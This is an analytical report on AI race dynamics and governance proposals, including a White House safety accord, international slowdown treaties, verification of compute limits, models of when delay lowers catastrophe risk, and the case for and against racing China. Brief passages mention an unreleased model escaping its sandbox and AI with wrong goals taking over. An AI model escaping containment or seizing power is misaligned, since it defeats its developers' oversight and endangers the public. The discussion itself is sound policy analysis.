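Sam Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also welcomed federal safety standards. Other industry leaders, including Elon Musk, said AI development needed to slow down. Only the first step, embedding evaluators, drew a specific promise from a rival, and it does not require any company to slow down.

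The companies' financial plans give some reason to doubt that they would slow down much voluntarily. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for its stock market listing described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning to investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI delayed its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Under these conditions, executives can sincerely want a joint slowdown and still find it very expensive to slow down alone.

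Critics had long accused Anthropic of exaggerating the dangers of AI or of seeking rules that would hurt its competitors, and Amodei mentions both accusations in his essay. The antitrust lawsuit over the proposed slowdown reflects a similar worry that companies might use safety to protect themselves from competition, as do the suspicions of Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson.

President Trump had also opposed calls for new safety rules, and his administration didn't want the United States to lose its edge over China. On September 29 he promised not to "stifle" AI. Later that day he announced an accord under which the companies would police themselves.

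### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Six companies signed the accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia. No Chinese developer took part. (Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so despite its name the accord isn't specifically about AI that far exceeds human experts.)

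The companies committed themselves to four layers of controls:

1. Internal controls monitor what each model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain access to other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
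3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees all this and hears from both the internal team and the auditors.

Each later layer can catch failures in the earlier ones. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings. An internal team can't do much about executives who ignore it, but it might have more influence if it also reported to the board.

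The accord creates no legal requirements and sets no penalties, though Trump described it as "morally binding". According to the text, governments might later turn the four layers into law. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3 the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on these:

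| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

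The last commitment is weaker than the others because the White House says only that each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by then, as quoted by Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They will also start up to a month before the companies need to have any standards to audit against. That could be useful if the auditors help write the standards. But the published commitments don't specify how strict the standards must be, so a company could pass its audit by setting lenient ones.

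The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Ferguson's role as a vice chair of the task force may reassure the companies that federal officials won't object, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs from suing.

### Safety effort without a speed limit

Gan expects that the accord will not slow the race, because each company still decides how much computing power to use for capability research and still gains as much as before by speeding up.

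The accord could still lower risk by getting companies to put more effort into safety. If the audits led all three companies in Gan's model to double the share of computing power they use for safety, from 5% to 10%, they would also raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to about 59%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 67.5%, but with the same share for safety and a common rule on research, it would be 5%.

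If Congress turned the four layers into law, the companies would have to comply, but they could still go as fast as they liked.

Gan may underestimate the accord because, in the model, extra safety work never forces a company to stop capability research. In practice, an auditor might find a problem so serious that the company stops training until it fixes it. The accord calls on companies to fix the problems they find, but it doesn't tell them to stop training in the meantime. Whether audits slow companies down will therefore depend mostly on how executives and directors respond to bad results.

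The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose estimates Gan uses, has described a different kind of rule, under which outside assessors would estimate the risk each company is creating and the government would cap that risk. A company that wanted to go faster would first have to become safer, so competition would reward safety research. The group estimates that this would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The assessors would need to estimate the risk reasonably well, which would be hard because developers themselves don't fully understand their models.

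### A slowdown led by the United States and China

The six companies' accord does not restrain developers in China. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project recommends but does not predict, the US and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group considers this plausible enough to aim for.

Developers can make AI more capable by using more computing power or by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same chips. In Plan A, the governments suppress progress in algorithms while computing power continues to grow. They regulate the largest data centers and require research ideas to be public.

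A treaty's limits on large data centers become less useful as algorithms improve. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that inspectors can watch ten million declared chips and that a hidden laboratory has ten thousand. To match what all the declared chips can do today, the laboratory would need algorithms a thousand times as efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, it would have them in just over six years. If the treaty slowed progress so that efficiency doubled only every two years, it would take about 20.

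Readers on the forum GreaterWrong disagreed about whether the plan would slow algorithmic progress enough. One argued that if researchers can still talk freely, they will probably discover a method efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that restricting giant data centers would then no longer prevent anyone from building such an AI. This reader wanted legal penalties for spreading advanced AI research, security clearances for advanced AI researchers, and Chinese and American officials and researchers permanently present in each other's laboratories.

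If that prediction is right, the treaty could fail even if both governments obeyed it. Defenders of Plan A replied that it already includes major efforts to slow algorithmic research. One of them, a forum commenter, also estimated that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power, which would make small groups unlikely to make the decisive discovery. That conclusion depends heavily on the commenter's estimate.

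Secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI was and whether developers' safety arguments were sound. If American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories, both governments would also learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and each could run it secretly on hardware that the other couldn't find. The treaty would then survive only if both governments were so worried about losing control of the AI that they refused to run it, which is much more worry than they would need to sign the treaty.

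Plan A also makes a late breakthrough more dangerous, because computing power keeps growing. If it doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in a decade. Anyone with access to a large data center who then found a much better algorithm could make a sudden leap. One commenter would instead restrict the supply of chips, which would also slow the improvement of algorithms, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

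According to another participant in the discussion, the project's members expect the treaty to break down eventually and the arms race to resume. They would still consider the treaty worthwhile if alignment research advanced further than capabilities while it lasted. This aim is more modest than permanent control, which makes the treaty easier to defend against the objection that no agreement lasts forever. However, if both sides expect the treaty to collapse, each has a reason to prepare for the collapse in secret.

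### Halting dangerous development

MIRI's researchers want governments to go further. Their November 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop dangerous advances in AI until people could develop it safely, but would allow continued use of existing systems. As in Plan A, the United States and China would lead. The treaty has no planned end date comparable to 2040.

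The draft would limit computing power and research, the two inputs that make AI more capable. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a twentieth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023, and require monitoring of runs above 10²². Owners of more than a small cluster of AI chips would have to keep them in declared facilities, where inspectors could check how the chips were used. The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. If a country seemed to be breaking the rules, others could respond with measures ranging from sanctions to force against its AI facilities.

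A halt has some practical advantages over a slowdown. Inspectors would only need to decide whether a training run had exceeded the limit, not whether a company had made its latest model safe enough to continue. Countries also wouldn't keep accumulating computing power for a late breakthrough. But they would have to give up much more and agree on when to lift the ban.

The draft is still partly open to the main objection to Plan A. Its researchers acknowledge that better algorithms could weaken the limits by achieving more with the same number of calculations, and that the political will for such a treaty doesn't yet exist. Some campaigners are trying to build political will for a less drastic agreement. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international deal to slow AI down.

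### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | Who is bound | What it limits | How others can check | What cheating costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nobody | Nothing yet | Governments would develop the tools | Nothing |
| Amodei's embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI, by their own promises | Nothing directly | Outsiders work inside the company | Damage to reputation |
| Amodei's coordination among democracies | Frontier companies in democratic countries | Unchecked progress | Embedded evaluators | Depends on future agreements or laws |
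| Amodei's global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Dangerous uses, untested releases or self-improvement | An unsolved problem, as Amodei acknowledges | Depends on the agreement |
| White House accord | Six American companies, voluntarily | Unsafe practices, but not speed | Internal teams, hired auditors and boards | No formal penalty |
| Plan A | The United States and China | Mainly progress in algorithms | Oversight of large data centers and public research | The arms race may resume |
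| MIRI's draft treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China | Large training runs and dangerous research | Chip tracking and inspections | Sanctions or, in extreme cases, force |

So far, developers have accepted the measures that slow them least. The race models predict this, but competition may not be the reason. Inspections and audits are also easier to arrange than a treaty, and it would make sense to have them in place before agreeing to limit the speed of development. If companies that had working evaluators still refused any joint limit, that would be better evidence that the first-mover prize was the reason.

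The harshest penalties may not be the most effective. A threat to destroy a data center could deter a small country, but the United States and China would each hesitate to attack another nuclear power. An agreement between them would depend mainly on each believing it would be worse off if the race resumed.

### What verification would have to detect

A limit on the speed of capability research is harder to verify than a safety procedure. An auditor can test whether a company's monitoring works, but verifying the limit requires finding out how the company uses its computing power. The same chips can be used to serve customers, do safety research or train a stronger model, so counting them would show only how much computing the company could do.

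Embedded evaluators could fill much of that gap at a declared site. They could not see a secret project elsewhere, so governments would also need to track chips from the factory onward. Tracking would still miss chips hidden before it began, and it would reveal little about researchers improving algorithms with very few chips.

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the July statement, has published a list of capabilities that would help governments with the last problem. With them, governments could track important AI researchers, monitor their computers and research, and have AI models refuse to help with work that speeds up AI research. They could also intervene suddenly in computing around the world or slow the production of advanced chips. Monitoring researchers might catch what data center inspectors would miss, but it would be far more intrusive.

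Several imperfect methods can work well together. Suppose inspections, chip tracking and reports from insiders would catch a violation 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, respectively. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 79%. In practice the methods would tend to fail together, since a government that could hide a site from inspectors could probably also hide its chips and choose loyal staff.

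Detection alone may not deter cheating. In the earlier example, a state gains 10 by cheating undetected and loses 20 if inspectors catch it, so a detection rate above one-third deters it. If the penalty is only 5, the rate has to exceed two-thirds. With no penalty, the state can still expect to gain from cheating unless detection is certain.

Rivals can punish a violation by racing again, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but only if they learn of it. The White House accord doesn't require companies to make their audit results public.

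## Whether slower development lowers total risk

Most of the 2026 proposals would give safety research more time. But if advanced AI would protect people from pandemics and wars, a slowdown also leaves them without that protection for longer. A slowdown lowers total risk only if the extra time reduces the risk from AI by more than the risk that builds up from other dangers during the delay.

### The condition for a worthwhile delay

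Suppose AGI arrives after *T* years. Let *p*(*T*) be the chance that its arrival causes a catastrophe, *b* the yearly hazard from all other causes, and *m* the share of *b* that a safe AGI would remove. The chance that humanity survives until some later year *H* is

e^(−*bT*) × (1 − *p*(*T*)) × e^(−(1 − *m*)*b*(*H* − *T*)).

The factors are the chances of surviving the wait, the transition and the years afterwards. Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to *T* shows that a little more delay helps if

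−*p*′(*T*)/(1 − *p*(*T*)) > *mb*.

The left side is the yearly proportional gain in the chance of a safe transition. The right side is the yearly hazard that a safe AGI would have removed. The rest of *b* cancels out, because people face it whether or not they wait. Binder (2021) derived a similar condition in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

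In an invented example, *b* is 0.2% a year, *m* is 0.8 and the transition risk is 10% today. Waiting then costs 0.16% a year, or 0.8% over five years. To make up for this, the chance of a safe transition has to rise from 90% to about 90.7%, so a five-year delay pays only if it cuts the transition risk to below about 9.3%. Changing one input at a time gives:

| Change to the example | Transition risk at the start | It must fall below |
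|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 9.3% |
| Other hazards are 1% a year | 10% | 6.3% |
| Other hazards are 0.02% a year | 10% | 9.9% |
| Safe AGI removes only 40% of them | 10% | 9.6% |
| The delay lasts 20 years | 10% | 7.1% |
| The transition is much riskier | 50% | 49.6% |
| The transition is much safer | 1% | 0.2% |

Delay is easiest to justify when the transition is dangerous and the other hazards are small. If the transition risk is below 0.8%, a five-year delay can't lower total risk, even if it eliminates the transition risk. But *m* could be negative, for instance if AGI spread new weapons among rival powers. Delay would then raise the chance of survival even if AI became no safer.

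The invented value of *b* probably favors hurrying too much. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, use a present hazard of about 0.1% a year for all man-made existential catastrophes. The nuclear experts' estimate of a 0.55% chance of extinction by 2100 comes to less than 0.01% a year. So if the aim is humanity's survival, a delay needs to achieve only a little to be worthwhile.

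### Why delay can fail

A delay lowers risk only if safety researchers use the time well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, set out the argument that alignment research depends on progress at the frontier. Researchers can't be sure that results from weak systems will carry over to strong ones, and strong systems can do some of the research themselves. If that is right, stopping capability research also slows safety research. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a pause can also come too early. People may then conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

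Dangerous systems already in use keep adding state risk during a pause, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If these systems add a hazard of 1% a year that a safe AGI would end, five years of waiting in the example would have to cut the transition risk from 10% to below 4.6% to lower total risk. Other hazards may also grow in the meantime. Bostrom expects that if death rates change sharply when AGI is close, they are more likely to rise than fall, because specialized AI could spread the ability to make biological weapons, while new medicines would still need long trials.

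Less careful developers may also catch up. Suppose a careful developer would use the five years to cut the transition risk to 6%, but a rival might build AGI first, with a 20% risk. The delay no longer lowers total risk once the rival's chance of building AGI first exceeds about 23%. A pause that binds only careful developers can therefore raise total risk even if their own research goes well.

### Why delay can succeed

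The main reason to think slower development lowers total risk is that safety knowledge accumulates. A method for detecting deception in one AI system may also work on its successors, so a month of research can lower the danger from every later system. In Gan's model of competing companies, a year of safety research at the usual level of effort cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

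At that rate, pausing for one more month of research removes about 8% of the danger still to come, but it also adds a month of exposure to the systems already in use. If the cumulative hazard ahead is 0.5, the pause lowers it by about 0.04, so it is worthwhile if current systems create a hazard of less than about 4% a month. Without any safety learning, the pause would only add exposure.

A second paper by the same economist, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), examines whether a regulator could guarantee both a limit on danger and a limit on delay. In its main scenario, the most advanced AI would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows if developers had learned nothing about safety. The hazard must be halved nearly six times to get below the limit. Each halving takes 2.9 months even if a company puts all its computing power into safety, so the work takes more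 than 17 months. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the regulator allows a delay of up to 12 months, for a total of 30. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both limits.

Under Gan's proposed schedule, a company first spends all its computing power on safety research, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Because its computing power keeps growing, a company that starts a year late can follow that path with one-eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves more for safety. Even at the lowest productivity at which one version of this schedule delivers both promised results, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. But customers would get nothing for the first two years in that case, so a company would be unlikely to adopt the schedule voluntarily.

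As with Plan A, the growth in computing power could be dangerous, and Bostrom warns of a sudden leap in capabilities when a pause ends.

All these results depend on how much safety research reduces hazard, which nobody has measured. A regulator can partly get around this by adjusting the pace as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish two ways to learn about a technology's dangers: learning by doing, which requires scaling it up, perhaps irreversibly, and learning by waiting, which postpones the benefits. They prove that a speed limit that changes with new evidence gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the developer privately learns. Their model has only one developer, so it doesn't include the danger that a rival will use the time to catch up.

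### Growth and existential risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the best-developed argument that slowing technology in general is a mistake. Their basic model treats all danger as state risk, so the hazard depends only on the current level of technology, *A*. Total risk is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there:

*X* = ∫ δ(*A*)/(speed at *A*) d*A*,

where δ(*A*) is the hazard and the chance of surviving forever is e^(−*X*). Faster progress shortens the time at every level, so it lowers *X* if *X* is finite. If technology stopped advancing while the hazard remained above zero, a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

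This works only if technology eventually becomes safe, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason why it might. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they will give up more for safety. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough, the hazard first rises and then falls as technology advances, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustrative simulation, the hazard peaks about 25 years from now and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ahead ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people skip ten years of danger.

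The conclusion is weaker for step risk, which fits the arrival of AGI better. In this case, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume the hazard is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. Doubling the speed halves the time a given advance takes but multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ, so the total risk of that advance changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). Speed therefore makes no difference if ζ is 1, but doubling it doubles the risk if ζ is 2. A richer society is willing to pay more for safety, which can offset some of the added risk.

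Their argument also concerns accelerating every technology together. If only AI sped up, it could advance faster than the safeguards. In one of their examples, safeguards improve only as time passes, so the hazard after *t* years is *A*/(1 + *t*)². If *A* grows as the square root of 1 + *t*, humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If *A* grows as (1 + *t*)^1.5, a catastrophe is certain. Whether faster development helps therefore depends largely on whether AI safety improves with time or with advances in AI.

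Another weakness of the argument that richer societies buy more safety is that it assumes policy weighs consumption against safety for society as a whole. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier version of the paper, objected that fear of being conquered can drive countries to spend on dangerous technology no matter how rich they are. The model does not include rivals. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result, and an AI race might be such a failure.

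The abstract of their December 2025 revision says the technology growth rate with the lowest risk is "typically positive and may easily be high." 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the revision, takes this to mean that slowing progress usually makes catastrophe more likely. But a positive rate could be far below the present one, and the passage 2PM quotes says faster growth can increase transition risk.

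### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom asks when a launch would be best for people who are alive today. If they have an average of 40 years left, and a safe superintelligence would extend this to 1,400 by curing disease and aging, then launching now increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence extended the average to only 60 years, the limit would be 33%.

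That comparison is between launching now and never launching, but people can also wait for AI to become safer. Bostrom's next model weighs this improvement against the deaths that occur in the meantime. The following table starts from a transition risk of 50% and compares the wait that maximizes life expectancy in his model with the wait that maximizes humanity's chance of survival, using the invented values of *b* and *m* from before:

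| Yearly fall in transition risk | Best wait for humanity's survival | Best wait for life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129 years | None |
| 10% | 33 years | 9 years |
| 50% | 8 years | 4 years |

The waits differ so much because ordinary deaths matter a great deal to the people who die but don't threaten humanity's survival. In Bostrom's model, waiting is futile for most people alive today if safety progress is slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if it is fast.

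But Bostrom's model overstates the harm of a short wait. It assumes that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which matches an average of 40 remaining years. The 170,000 daily deaths he cites come to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, since most people are not yet old. If the transition risk falls by 10% a year, launching is best in the model once that risk is below about 19%. With the actual death rate, the threshold starts at about 6% and rises as today's population ages.

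Bostrom's most practical suggestion is to move quickly until AGI is possible and then pause before deploying it fully. He expects the first weeks or months of the pause to be unusually productive, because researchers could study the real system and use it in their work. Progress would stay fast for perhaps another year and then slow down. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts months or a few years, and hurrying beforehand is sometimes worthwhile because the productive period starts sooner.

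A plan to pause between building AGI and deploying it works only if the system is safe during the pause. An unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox in 2026, which is a reason to doubt that AGI would be safe at that stage. If a system can do serious damage while its developer is still testing it, some of the pause has to come before the system is built.

### Lives lost, future generations and attitudes to risk

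About 310 million people would die during a five-year delay at the present rate. If a safe AGI would save all of them, and the only aim is for as many living people as possible to benefit from it, the delay would have to cut the transition risk from 10% to below about 6.5%, instead of 9.3%. The threshold would lie between these two figures if AGI could prevent only some of these deaths, or if new treatments took years to reach people.

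A longer delay is easier to justify if future generations count. Extinction would prevent all their lives, while a delay of a few decades would take up only a tiny part of a future that might last millions of years. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be best from this point of view if they lower existential risk. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a warning that the paper leaves out this perspective and can't be used to determine which timeline is best overall. Existing people may also care about more than their own lifespans, such as whether their grandchildren grow up or humanity continues after them.

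The highest acceptable risk also depends on how risk-averse people are. Few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. With the mild risk aversion that Bostrom takes from health economics, the 97% limit falls to about 93%. For someone who values 1,400 years only twice as much as 40, it falls to 50%.

Averages can also hide who gains and who loses. Bostrom writes in a footnote that *x* can stand for the expected share of people who die. By that calculation, a launch would be worthwhile even if it were certain to kill 97% of humanity, as long as the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Most people would surely reject that, which suggests that life expectancy is a poor guide when the risk is very high.

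People alive today also have conflicting interests. A healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for a safer launch that a 90-year-old wouldn't live to see. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off favors an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. They would still be accepting a risk for everyone else, including children who can't consent to it.

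In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's paper a case for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. The criticism is fair for the scenarios in which Bostrom recommends hurrying toward AGI. But in his models, waiting years is better when the initial risk is high and safety research is reasonably productive, and he says the models don't support any particular policy on their own.

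### Cooperation without delay

Developers can cooperate on safety without slowing down. They could share safety methods, or agree to move some computing power from serving customers to safety research without reducing capability research. In the invented example, cutting the transition risk from 10% to 9% with no delay raises the chance of survival more than cutting it to 8.5% with a five-year delay. Developers could even reach AGI sooner if they pooled their computers.

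Safety methods may do less good if developers respond by taking more risk, as racing companies do in Gan's model. Binder also warns that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish developers who value their own survival should accept more risk than is best for humanity.

Competition speeds up AI development but may not speed up safety work as much. Even if safety research depends on access to advanced systems, a race may leave little time to study each one. If new models arrive every three months instead of every twelve, researchers have four times as many systems to study but a quarter of the time for each before the next appears.

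A developer can also slow down without an agreement if it is far enough ahead. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is only a few months.

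## The argument for racing a rival state

Many people who want the United States to race to AGI accept that AGI could cause a catastrophe, but they think the outcome would be worse if China built it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*.

### The case for racing

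In its strongest form, the argument runs:

1. China will try to build superintelligence whatever the United States does, and it is able to compete.
2. The first state to succeed will gain a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other state.
3. It matters enormously which state that is, because a dictatorship could use the advantage to make itself permanent.
4. A state that is well ahead can later give up part of its lead to make its AI safe, but a state in a close race can't.
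5. So the United States should race and build the largest lead it can.

Aschenbrenner also argues against relying on a treaty. Nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because each side kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. A treaty that left both sides with none would have been fragile, since whichever side secretly built a few first could dominate the other. He thinks an AI treaty would be fragile in the same way if a lead of a few months were decisive. He would instead offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology in return for a promise of noninterference and a share of the benefits.

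Other people defend parts of this argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both said a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. Amodei's later proposal for a global speed limit shows that someone can want democracies to stay ahead without wanting them to go as fast as possible. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI could make relations between states more stable. If the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before AGI, when neither side knows where it stands, then the danger is a state risk, which is a reason to get through that period quickly.

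### Whether China will race anyway

China's ability to compete is easier to establish than its intentions. Aschenbrenner pointed out that in a decade China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and that it could steal algorithms from poorly secured American companies. He also warned against writing off a competitor that hasn't yet made a serious effort. Google, for example, looked far behind OpenAI when ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but was a strong rival a year and a half later.

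But in October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concluded that China did not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Neither China nor the United States had imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States had repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports and allowed Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions. A government that believed it was in a race for national survival would probably not do that.

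Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reached a similar conclusion in 2025, but they also wrote the 2026 paper, with Matthew Rendall, so the two papers are not independent. A secret Chinese program would also leave little public evidence.

The argument works only if China would race regardless of what the United States does. If Chinese leaders would race mainly because they feared an American victory, then by racing, the United States could prompt the Chinese effort it was trying to beat.

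### How much the winner would gain

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War as his example of a decisive lead. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years more advanced. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because AI would compress decades of military research into that time. If AI improved itself very quickly, a few months might be enough.

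Critics can accept that a lead of this size would be decisive and still doubt that any state could gain one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI advancing through numbered levels. A state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but not one at level 29. The rival could stay close by copying what the leader's public models do, or by stealing a finished model. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would stop the most determined attack by a powerful state.

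The leader would also have to overcome its rival's nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expects that AI will find hidden submarines and that swarms of tiny drones will disable missiles before launch. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* summarizes the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence had designed them. An attack on an arsenal also has to be almost perfect, because a few dozen surviving warheads could still destroy the attacker's cities.

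A runaway intelligence explosion is the most likely way for one state to gain a huge lead over its rivals, but it also makes that state more likely to lose control of its AI. If that happened, no state would have a decisive advantage.

Some RAND analysts doubt that the race has a finish line. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* describes the competition as a marathon to spread AI through the economy. A July 2026 RAND analysis adds that a country could lose the sprint to advanced AI and still pull ahead later if it were better at withstanding the disruptions AI causes.

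### How much it matters who wins

Past dictators had to worry about coups and uprisings. Aschenbrenner argues that a dictator with perfectly obedient AI soldiers, police and informers would not, so the regime might never end. This is a strong reason to care who builds superintelligence first. But as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, an American monopoly on superintelligence could also produce a dictator in the United States. The case for racing therefore depends on how likely lasting tyranny is after each country's victory, and nobody can assume that the American risk is zero.

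How much extra danger a state should accept in order to win depends on how bad it would be to lose. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the rival is certain to race. If the home state holds back, the rival wins, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the home state races too, it wins 70% of the time, but the chance of catastrophe rises. Let a safe victory for the home state be worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and a safe victory for the rival *v*. If *s* is the chance that a race between the two ends safely, racing is better when

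*s*(0.7 + 0.3*v*) > 0.8*v*.

| Value of a safe victory by the rival (*v*) | Highest risk of catastrophe at which racing is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 53% |
| 0.1 | 89% |

(In the basic race model, *v* is one minus enmity.) Two people who agree on every forecast can therefore still disagree about racing. Someone should accept only a little more risk to prevent Chinese dominance if they think it would be nearly as good as American dominance, but a great deal more if they think it would be almost as bad as extinction.

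### What racing adds to the danger

Advocates of racing often hope that technical research will make AGI safe in time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such research deals mainly with one danger, that AI with the wrong goals will take over. They list four others:

- People could use an obedient AGI to seize power.
- A state could start a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- A series of AI-driven disruptions could weaken society until it collapsed.
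- Competition could push people to hand over power to AI systems little by little, even if each system did what its users wanted.

Reducing these dangers requires laws, treaties and institutions as well as better algorithms. Legislatures and diplomats can't work twice as fast when AI improves twice as fast, and the secrecy of a race makes public debate harder.

Racing leaves researchers less time to study each system, and it can also make technical safety research less useful. Much of this research is testing models for dangerous abilities or hidden goals. Finding either one reduces the danger only if the developer is willing to stop, and a state that puts speed first has less reason to stop.

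Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are especially worried about nuclear war. Nuclear deterrence works because each side knows it could retaliate after an attack. AI could weaken that confidence in three ways. Autonomous weapons might destroy missiles or command centers very quickly. Better intelligence might reveal where submarines and mobile launchers are hidden, and a state that merely suspected its own could be found might keep its weapons ready for immediate launch. AI advice could also shorten the time leaders take to decide, leaving less time to correct a false alarm.

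They acknowledge that AI could instead make these decisions more reliable, but a race leaves less time to find out whether it would. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that, because AI capability is hard to measure, both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win.

### When holding back is better

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarize the choice in four payoff tables, revising the payoffs as their argument proceeds. In every version, a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0. The other payoffs appear below, with two calculations of how likely the rival must be to hold back before the home state should do so too:

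| Version | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | If the rival's choice is independent | If racing makes the rival certain to race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | Never better | Above 67% |
| A race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | Never better | Above 33% |
| Winning brings less power | 3 | 3 | 1 | Never better | Above 33% |
| Cooperation brings more benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | Above 33% | Above 20% |

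The payoffs are intended only to rank the outcomes, so the percentages are illustrations rather than estimates.

In the third version, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true in the strict sense, because a state does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but racing is still better if there is any chance that the rival will race. If the rival chooses independently, the case for restraint therefore depends on the last step, in which mutual restraint becomes more valuable than winning alone. Aschenbrenner would reject that step, since he expects any agreement to collapse.

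The 33% in the last version also depends on the payoffs. If mutual restraint is worth 4 instead of 5, the rival must be at least 50% likely to hold back. If being the only one to hold back is worth −3 instead of 0, because the winner would treat the loser terribly, the rival must be at least 67% likely to hold back. But if a race between the two is worth −1, because it would probably end in extinction, holding back is better even against a rival that is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this possibility in a footnote but don't take a position on what to do about such a rival. In RAND's model of two countries, by contrast, racing against a rival that races is always better than holding back.

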